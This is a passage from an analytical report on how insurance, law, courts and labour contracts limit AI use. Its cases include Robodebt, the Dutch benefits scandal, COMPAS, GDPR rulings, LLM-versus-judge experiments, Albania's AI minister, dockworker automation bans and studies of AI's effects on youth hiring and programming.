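Claims would exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 customers used the same model, and it either worked for everyone or failed for everyone, claims would still average $10 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

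The second insurer needs about $1 billion in reserve. If investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that money, the reserve costs $50 million a year, or $50,000 per policy, on top of $10,000 in expected claims. Few businesses would pay $60,000 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The first insurer could hold perhaps $20 million in reserve and charge about $11,000 per policy.

Real AI risk lies between these cases. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, according to Trout and colleagues, but their customers use different versions and give their agents different powers. If only a tenth of the risk is shared, the insurer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $1 billion. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a loss expected once in 200 years, so this insurer could satisfy the rules and still go bankrupt.

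Trout and colleagues suggest that ordinary policies should exclude failures of the underlying model for now. This would protect insurers but leave customers without cover for failures they cannot control. It could also lead to disputes over whether the model or the customer's settings caused a loss, which can be impossible to establish without good logs.

Cyber insurance offers some evidence, though limited, that insurers can manage failures that hit many customers at once. The NotPetya computer attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. But much of the cost of NotPetya fell on property insurers whose premiums had never accounted for cyberattacks. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers fought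 the claim for years under an exclusion for acts of war.

### The nuclear precedent

Insurers faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Electric utilities would not build reactors without insurance, and private insurers could not offer enough to cover a major accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million from the government and capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by the industry. The table shows the current arrangement, with amounts from Trout and colleagues. An inflation adjustment in 2023 raised the pool somewhat.

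| Damage | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The reactor operator's private insurers |
| Next $13 billion or so | All reactor operators, in payments due only after an accident |
| Anything more | Nobody automatically |

Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but the Act commits Congress only to consider further compensation. The upper layers are also untested. The worst US accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses.

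Trout and colleagues propose a similar structure for AI disasters, in which private insurance pays first, then an industry pool, then the government. Trout would also require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. No developer could meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned alone. Members of a mutual would pay for one another's accidents, which would give them a reason to inspect one another.

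The nuclear model is hard to apply to AI in some respects. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", whereas a reactor accident usually has an obvious place and time. AI also has fewer companies to share the cost. A $13 billion pool requires about $137 million for each of roughly 95 reactors, but it would require $2.6 billion from each of five AI developers.

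Critics of a liability cap argue that it subsidizes risk. Suppose a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk is worthwhile for society because it avoids $50 million of expected damage. But if the industry's liability is capped at $13.5 billion, the safeguard reduces the industry's expected liability by only $6.75 million a year, so the developer has little financial reason to buy it.

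The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that this subsidy was worth about $600,000 per year for each nuclear reactor. Trout and colleagues point out that the government has made a small profit from the system, but this is weak evidence about the subsidy, because no accident has yet been large enough to reach the cap. Trout argues that a high enough cap would do little harm, since companies probably take few extra precautions against damage beyond a certain size. This is plausible for a small developer, which would go bankrupt long before it had paid $13.5 billion, but much less convincing for one with $100 billion in assets, because the cap would prevent victims from claiming most of that money.

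### Insurers as safety regulators

Insurers have a reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. In 1894, property insurers worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories to test equipment. Its mark became a common condition of insurance, and building codes later required certified products. Car insurance provides more direct evidence that insurers can prevent accidents. Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied US drivers who let an insurer monitor their driving in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them about 30% safer.

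Insurance can also weaken safety, because a company that will not bear the full cost of an accident has less reason to avoid one. Cyber insurers have had trouble countering this effect, though some required useful precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) found that insurers also steered hacked companies to lawyers who kept damaging findings secret, which reduced the companies' legal liability but made it harder for anyone to learn from the attacks.

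The difference lies partly in what insurers can observe. A car insurer can measure hard braking, and safer driving directly reduces its claims. A cyber insurer struggles to measure security against attackers who keep changing their methods, and may find defending a lawsuit cheaper than preventing a break-in. AI agents are more like the cyber case, since their logs can reveal a dangerous fault but can also help a victim sue. Trout argues that clear, strict liability would help because there would then be little reason to hide evidence of carelessness.

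Insurers could probably improve safety at small businesses that use agents by requiring a confirmation step or restricting what an agent can access. They have much less influence over the largest developers, for whom losing a $50 million policy would be a minor inconvenience. An insurer that excludes AI has no financial reason to make it safer. For insurers that do cover AI, the best evidence that the tests work would be that customers whose agents pass them later have fewer losses, but there are still too few claims to tell.

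## AI decisions made in the name of the state

When a government uses an AI system to decide someone's benefits or prison sentence, the decision needs legitimacy as well as accuracy. The person affected must obey it even if she thinks it is wrong, and she doesn't have the choice a business has to insure itself against the system's mistakes or do without the system.

Welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands show how much harm a government can do when it automates decisions without protecting the people affected. Both systems were far simpler than today's AI: Australia's did little more than arithmetic, and the Dutch one gave applications a statistical risk score. They therefore don't show how often a modern model would make mistakes. But much of the harm came from the rules officials applied and the way they treated people who objected, which better software would not have changed.

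### Robodebt's false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services built the scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a total for the year. The software divided that total evenly across fortnights and compared the average with the fortnightly earnings the person had reported.

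Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports that she now earns nothing. Averaging treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (simplified figures), the software calculates:

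Overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450

Debt = 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

She owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for the official inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people without standard full-time jobs. These people also often need benefits.

The department asked people to correct the figures themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't, it could use the average. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, or about A$2,000 each.

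Government lawyers had warned before the launch that the method was probably unlawful. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members later rejected the method in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the department avoided appealing to a level where decisions were published. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one debt raised by this method was unlawful.

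A 2020 settlement worth A$1.2 billion consisted mostly of refunds and canceled debts, with only A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It rejected former prime minister Scott Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was established practice, and recommended referring several unnamed people for criminal prosecution or civil action, according to the Goulburn Post.

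### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model used nationality as a risk factor, so a parent without Dutch citizenship was more likely to face a check. Staff who examined a file could not see why the model had selected it.

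The authority also demanded full repayment for small mistakes. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the state paid €9,000 and the parents owed €3,000. If the parents could prove they had paid only €2,500 of their share, the authority could reclaim the whole €9,000. Under this rule, a perfectly accurate model would have ruined more families than an inaccurate one, because it would have found every shortfall.

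In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary inquiry called the childcare benefits scandal an "unprecedented injustice". Mark Rutte's government resigned over it on January 15, 2021. Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister and led the next government. The state promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, and more than 40,000 parents have since qualified.

The table compares the protections that failed.

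| Protection | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | No law allowed a debt based on averaged income alone | Officials and judges read the law as requiring full repayment, a reading the highest administrative court later abandoned |
| Burden of proof | People had to disprove the debt | Parents had to document every cost, often without knowing what was missing |
| Appeal | People won individual cases, but the scheme continued | The highest administrative court upheld full repayment until October 2019 |
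| A named official who answers for the decision | Many debts went out with no official reviewing them | Staff signed decisions without knowing why the model had flagged the family |

More accurate software would have fixed part of Robodebt. The woman in the example would never have received a debt notice if the system had used her actual fortnightly pay. But a system that was wrong about only 1% of 400,000 people would still send 4,000 of them false debts. Each would need to find out how the department had calculated the debt and reach someone with the power to cancel it. The Dutch case shows that human review is not enough if the reviewer can't see the reasons for the result.

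### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

Courts offer the protections that Robodebt lacked, since a judge hears both sides, gives reasons and can be overruled on appeal. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could still use a score whose calculation nobody in the courtroom could inspect.

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret, and that the score described groups of offenders rather than him.

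The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required written warnings about the program's secrecy and possible racial bias. The court allowed judges to use a score to help decide whether an offender can live safely in the community, but not to decide whether to imprison him or for how long. This distinction is hard to apply, because a judge who relies on a low score to grant probation is also using it to decide not to imprison the offender.

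COMPAS was also not very accurate. Dressel and Farid reported in 2018 that it correctly predicted whether defendants would be arrested again about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people recruited online who had read a short description of each defendant. A more accurate score would have been harder to justify ignoring, but Loomis could still have complained that he could not examine how the company had weighed the facts about him.

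### Europe's limit on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This is a non-technical constraint because the right applies however accurate the system is. There are exceptions for explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that national or EU law authorizes with suitable safeguards. If the decision is based on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

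In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scoring by the German agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided the rule on automated decisions by leaving the final step to a bank that nearly always followed the score.

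A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, whereas Loomis had no comparable right. A complex formula alone would not be enough, but the company could, for example, tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

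Article 22 of the GDPR would not necessarily prevent another scheme like Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt program. A legislature can authorize automated benefit decisions, or a government can have an official approve them. European regulators say the official must have real authority to change the result, but someone with two minutes per file may rarely use it. Criminal sentencing falls under a separate EU directive with a similar rule, and the EU's AI Act classifies AI that helps judges apply the law as high-risk.

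Since 2017, German federal agencies have been able to fully automate a decision if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion. Such decisions can include a tax calculation, but not a judgment about whether a parent acted in good faith.

### The same case before judges and language models

Robodebt and COMPAS did narrow calculations. Today's language models can read a case file and write a reasoned judgment, so researchers have begun to compare them with human judges.

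In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

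Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a lawsuit by a passenger injured in a friend's car. They varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law gave a fixed rule or a flexible standard, according to *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* on the legal blog Lawtee. The main question was which state's law applied. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time.

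If each judge had a 52% chance of following the law, two people with identical claims before different judges would get opposite results about half the time:

2 × 0.52 × 0.48 ≈ 0.50

This result casts doubt on the belief that human judges treat like cases alike. However, Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, and they acknowledge that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows. The judges also worked from a short written file with nothing at stake, and nobody had to decide which witness was lying. The experiment is good evidence that a model from 2025 could apply a stated legal rule more reliably than judges under these conditions, but it is weak evidence about trials, where much of the work is establishing what happened.

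### What people accept

Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans to read about a tenant and a landlord who use AI for legal advice. The two fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool tries to settle the dispute without a human judge. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the benefits of each use outweighed the risks. The averages were slightly favorable, at 3.28 for settling the dispute and 3.29 for legal advice. Participants worried most about errors. For the tool that replaced the judge, their next concern was the lack of human qualities such as empathy.

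People who considered AI fair were more willing to accept its use, but people's opinions of German courts made no detectable difference. This suggests that distrust of judges is not why people favor AI.

Kieslich and colleagues cite earlier surveys in Germany and the Netherlands that reported low approval for AI in the legal system. The results may not conflict, because a rent dispute is less frightening than a criminal trial, and the tool in the story might only propose a settlement. Most people polled will never face the decision, so a majority of voters could approve of a harsh welfare algorithm that they never expect to be subject to.

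### The case for an AI judge

Supporters of AI judges have a strong fairness argument. A defendant's sentence should depend on what he did and what the law provides, not on which judge he gets. If software applies the law more accurately and consistently than human judges, insisting on a human means accepting more wrong decisions, often against people who can't afford an appeal.

Delay in the courts is another injustice. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the EU. A cheap AI judge could hear cases that otherwise wait for years.

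In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but this does not entitle her to make him eat it. On this view, people who must obey a decision need to be able to question, and ultimately remove, whoever makes it. The Robodebt victims could do neither for years, and they would have had the same complaint about a system that made fewer mistakes.

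People have limited control over human judges too, which weakens the reply. US federal judges hold office for life, and Congress has removed only eight through impeachment. A government could withdraw a faulty AI model within hours. It could also allow appeals to a human court, publish test results and appoint an official to answer for the system. With these measures, a legislature could give an AI judge much of the legitimacy of a human one.

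Eric Posner nevertheless doubts that AI will replace judges soon. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he argued that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. This is a weak reason to prefer humans, since legally irrelevant sympathy swayed the judges in his own experiments. His point that courts belong to a larger political structure is more persuasive. In a close case, he wants a human to make the choice so that people can argue about it.

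Consistency also has a drawback, because courts that shared one model would share its mistakes, as Waymo's cars do. Higher courts would no longer see the disagreements between judges that help them notice hard questions. Whoever controlled the model's updates could also change the outcomes of thousands of cases at once. A government that wanted to jail its critics today would have to pressure many independent judges, but if courts shared a model, it might need to alter only one system. Elections and appeals would be slow to reverse such a change, especially if the government kept the model secret.

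These dangers are greatest in criminal trials and disputes with the state. They are much smaller in private arbitration, where both sides have agreed to the procedure, at least if neither had to accept it in the small print of a consumer contract. Posner expects that AI may be adopted in arbitration before it is in courts, and the American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI system for it.

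Courts can also gain much of the speed of automation without letting AI decide cases. Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with only general technology training, or no assistant. The judges used it mainly for legal research and drafting, and they still decided the cases. A district with median exposure to judges who had both the assistant and the specific training resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

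Appeals fell slightly, which suggests the judges did not become careless, but the appeal rate misses errors that people cannot afford to contest. The estimate also compares districts rather than individual judges, so it is less direct than the random assignment implies. The 6.3% gain will not clear Pakistan's backlog, but it came without changing who had the right to decide cases.

### Albania's AI minister

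In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI avatar, as the world's first virtual minister. He promised it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". If Diella chose the winners of government contracts, Albania would have gone further than any other state in giving authority to an AI.

In practice, Diella answers questions on the government's online services portal, and it has delivered a video address to parliament. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported no evidence that it made decisions. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reported that it was still a chatbot in February 2026. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the decree that formed the cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and operating Diella. In September 2026, he told the United Nations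 that Diella's purpose was to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind the appointment of Diella, an AI system, as a minister, arguing that they created a ministry without a legal basis. The court rejected the request in October 2026, mostly because the decrees set no general rule that it could review and the lawmakers lacked standing. It added that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026). In its full reasons, published in November, the court described Diella as an AI platform, not an official or a constitutional body (JavaNews.al, *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI*, 2026). Prime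 Minister Edi Rama therefore kept Diella as a minister, but the title gives it no power to award contracts.

The agency that runs Diella has become the subject of a corruption case. In December 2025, a court placed senior officials under house arrest as prosecutors investigated the agency's tenders, and the inquiry into alleged bid-rigging was still open when Diella completed its first year, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations don't concern the chatbot itself, but the people accused would have been in a position to set up and maintain any system that judged bids.

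Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, warns that a system nobody can audit would make rigged contract awards easier to hide, because an insider could alter the code or the training data without leaving an obvious trace. A system that hasn't been tampered with could still help spot suspicious bids. Before letting the system award contracts, Albania would need to publish the criteria, let losing bidders see and challenge their scores, and name an official outside the agency who could overturn the result.

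## Dockworkers and the automation of US ports

The union representing dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts has won a contract that bans fully automated terminals until September 30, 2030. The ban is a non-technical constraint because it applies no matter how well the machines work.

Most port automation is older and simpler than today's AI. Rotterdam opened a terminal with driverless container carriers in 1993, and much of the equipment still follows programmed routes inside a fenced yard. But the dispute is a clear case of workers refusing machines that already do the same jobs at other ports.

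### The 2024 strike and the new contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. In July 2023 its president, Harold Daggett, promised to fight automation across the maritime industry. The union's contract at the time already prohibited fully automated terminals, according to S&P Global (2023). In June 2024 the union broke off talks on a new contract because a gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, was processing trucks without union labor.

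About 45,000 dockworkers stopped work on October 1, 2024. *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos* (Schuler, 2025) reports that they returned after three days with a tentative deal on wages, and that the two sides extended the old contract to January 15, 2025, to settle the rest. In December, President-elect Donald Trump sided with the union on automation. The employers settled in January without a second strike, and nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract in February, according to Fortune (2025).

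The *Master Contract* of the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' group, raises the top wage from $39 an hour before the strike to $63 by October 2029, an increase of 62%. It prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also prohibits remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.

Employers may install semi-automated cranes that stack containers in the yard. A union member may operate such a crane from a distance but must control its vertical and horizontal movements. Each new crane needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. This staffing rule may matter more than the ban, because a terminal with a single supervisor would break the rule but arguably not be "devoid of human interaction". At automated terminals abroad, one person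 often looks after several yard cranes, which accounts for much of the labor saving.

An employer that wants new technology must notify the union before buying it. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on staffing and worker protections. If they fail, a committee drawn equally from both sides has 30 days to resolve the dispute, and any unresolved issues go to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the arbitration. The union can delay semi-automated equipment for seven months or more, but it has no permanent veto.

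A terminal that breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day, a modest sum for a large port business. But if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the dockworkers may stop work.

### Automated ports abroad

All ten of the largest US container ports use some automation, and four use automated equipment to move cargo, according to *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The foreign ports that the GAO selected for comparison generally used more. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, scores ports on how much automation and related technology they have, not on how well they work. The ten US ports average 3.7, compared with 7.9 for ports abroad.

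The evidence that automation makes ports faster is weak. Some people at the ports told GAO that it improved safety and efficiency, but one port's automated equipment worked more slowly than conventional equipment. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in 2018 that operating costs at automated ports had fallen by 15% to 35%, but productivity had also fallen by 7% to 15%. A terminal owner can still profit from slower machines if they are cheap enough to run, but importers benefit only if the owner passes on the savings. Even without a union contract, a port might have reason to reject machines that are slower than a good crew.

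Researchers also disagree about how automation affects jobs. Two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have automated under a separate West Coast contract. A 2022 study commissioned by the West Coast dockworkers' union concluded that automation had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain. A study for the employers that year found that paid hours at the two terminals had risen by 31.5% since 2015, as they handled more cargo. Both could be right if the terminals used more labor than before but less than conventional terminals would have needed for the same cargo.

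### Large losses for a few people

Suppose that automating the ports would save American consumers $340 million a year, or about $1 each, and would cost 2,000 dockworkers $60,000 each in lost pay:

Total gain = 340 million × $1 = $340 million

Total loss = 2,000 × $60,000 = $120 million

The country would be $220 million better off, but hardly anyone will write to a member of Congress over a dollar, while a dockworker has good reason to picket for weeks to save $60,000 a year. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger groups whose members each have little to gain or lose.

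The dockworkers had a strong motive and were also hard to work around. Before the strike, JPMorgan analysts estimated that it would cost the US economy $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion a day, though ships could make up part of the loss by unloading later. At the old top wage, 45,000 strikers gave up about $14 million in pay for each eight-hour day. By the lower estimate, the economy lost about $270 for every dollar of pay the strikers gave up.

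In the example, employers could pay the 2,000 dockworkers their full lost wages, and everyone else would still be $220 million ahead. Such a bargain is hard to make because the dockworkers' power comes from their ability to stop cargo by striking. Once the machines are running, they lose that power and have to trust their employers to keep paying.

### What has bought consent

Successful bargains have usually dealt with this problem by setting money aside or guaranteeing pay in advance. In 1960, West Coast employers agreed to pay $29 million into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings over five and a half years. In return, the union gave up work rules that had blocked new machinery. New York dockworkers later accepted smaller crews in exchange for 1,600 hours' guaranteed pay a year. In Rotterdam, a 2016 strike over new automated terminals led to a deal that ruled out forced dismissals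 until mid-2020 and let older workers reduce their hours.

East Coast dockworkers also share in the savings from shipping containers, an earlier technology that eliminated much of the work of loading loose cargo by hand. Since 1960, employers have paid a royalty on containers that union members did not pack, and the USMX contract continues it. Two royalties of $1 per ton of cargo supplement the dockworkers' wages, and a third pays for their healthcare. The payment rises with the amount of cargo, so the workers gain when the port becomes busier.

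These deals can be expensive, and they mainly protect people who already have jobs. A young person the port would have hired ten years later has no vote on the contract and receives none of the money.

### Drivers and dismissal laws

Taxi and truck drivers have a similar motive to resist automation but much less power to stop it. A robotaxi company does not need taxi drivers, so a taxi strike would bring it more customers. Drivers' unions therefore turn to politicians.

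In 2025, Boston city councilors supported by the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, proposed requiring a human operator in every driverless taxi. In January 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis outside New York City. Drivers' unions objected, and she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

The Teamsters have done worse in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a person in heavy driverless trucks, and the state's April 2026 rules opened the way for such trucks. The Teamsters depended on legislation that one governor could veto, while the dockworkers could close the ports without any politician's vote.

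Courts can also protect workers from replacement by AI, though few have done so. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities published in December 2025, an arbitration panel ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a map-data worker after automating his job. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to perform. The panel held that adopting AI was a business choice by the company, not such a change. A court in Hangzhou ruled similarly in a case publicized in 2026, in which a company had offered a worker a different job at much lower pay.

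These decisions limit the grounds for dismissal, but a company can still use the AI and stop hiring. American workers generally have less protection, because most employers can dismiss staff for any reason that is not specifically illegal. Since 2025, New York State has asked companies to disclose whether automation contributed to a mass layoff, but disclosure does not prevent the layoff.

### Why most office workers cannot do the same

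Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and the share is lower in finance. An accountant who stops work also causes much less immediate disruption than a crane operator, because clients can wait a few days and the firm can send the files to another office or, increasingly, to an AI system.

Some white-collar workers do have this kind of power. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. They had a strong union and supplied scripts that the studios could not easily get elsewhere.

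Most office workers may also have no moment at which to strike. A company can reduce its staff by leaving jobs unfilled, and the people it would have hired do not know that they would have been hired. In the United States and France, the decline in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI has come largely from reduced hiring.

### Evidence on AI and young workers

Three studies published between August and October 2026 compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do or assist with. The table shows what happened to young workers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

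| Country and ages | Measure | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| United States, 22–25 | Change in employment by June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France, 21–29 | Change in permanent hires by March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate, before November 2022 and before August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The American figures come from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, who used payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. If young workers' employment in exposed jobs had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs, it would have been 1.10 times its 2022 level. It was in fact 0.89 times that level, which is 19% lower:

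1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of economy-wide job losses.

They do not claim that AI caused the gap. It remains when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so neither a slump in technology nor expensive borrowing seems to explain it fully. But in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the same work, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and that some of the trends began before ChatGPT.

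In France, *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October, found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. The study estimates that there were about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the most exposed occupations. Young people were also leaving these jobs less often. Their departures fell by 23%, compared with 6% in the least exposed jobs, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. When fewer people leave, a firm of constant size has fewer vacancies to fill, so lower hiring does not necessarily mean fewer jobs, though it still makes a first job harder to find.

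By contrast, Statistics Canada economists found in labor force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 that youth hiring fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in jobs where AI could replace people. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author, cites tariffs, immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic as competing explanations, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but firms may have hired too many programmers in 2020 and 2021.

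The three studies use different age groups and measures, so they do not strictly contradict one another. AI seems likely to have had a modest effect on entry-level hiring in some occupations, especially in the United States, but none of the studies can cleanly separate that effect from everything else that happened after 2022.

### More code than finished software

Programming is a useful test of how much work AI can replace, because programmers adopted it early and their work leaves detailed records. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose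 use had not changed.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with practice. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. But engineers check one another's changes before accepting them, and the number of changes per reviewer doubled. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more changes than human review did. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. The output figures are for code changes rather than finished products, so customers may not have received twice as much useful software.

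In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but developers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan. App stores received somewhat more new apps, but total app usage did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As a simplified example, suppose that finished software depends equally on coding (C) and on other human work (H), such as testing and deciding what to build. Both start at 1, and an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula:

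Output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, and the human work stays the same, output rises to about 1.24. Even unlimited coding would raise it only to 1.26. A firm in this position would gain more from speeding up its testing than from buying a better coding model.

The gap may narrow. The data cover only public projects and the early use of autonomous coding agents, and code written today may not reach users for months, as Quartz (2026) notes. AI may also take over more of the testing. For now, the steps that aren't automated limit how many programmers a firm can do without, even though nobody has refused the technology.

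### Slowing automation to protect livelihoods

People who lose a long-held job often never recover their old income. A 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs still earned about 25% less than expected several years later. A 55-year-old crane operator with few other skills could lose more.

Slower automation lets retirement do much of the work. If 4% of a port's workers retire each year and the port does not replace them, its workforce falls by about 22% over a six-year contract without a single dismissal:

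1 − 0.96⁶ ≈ 0.22

Economists usually reply that society should protect workers' incomes rather than particular jobs. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) notes that earlier technologies created jobs that offset the ones they destroyed. It favors training workers and spreading AI through the economy. It also warns that some employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, in which case restricting AI would save few of those jobs.

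The reply is persuasive about the economy as a whole, but new jobs may go to different people in different towns. It also depends on someone compensating the losers. The main US program for workers displaced by foreign trade stopped accepting new applicants in 2022, after Congress failed to renew it. Dockworkers who doubt that a similar program for automation would last have good reason to prefer a contract they can enforce by striking.

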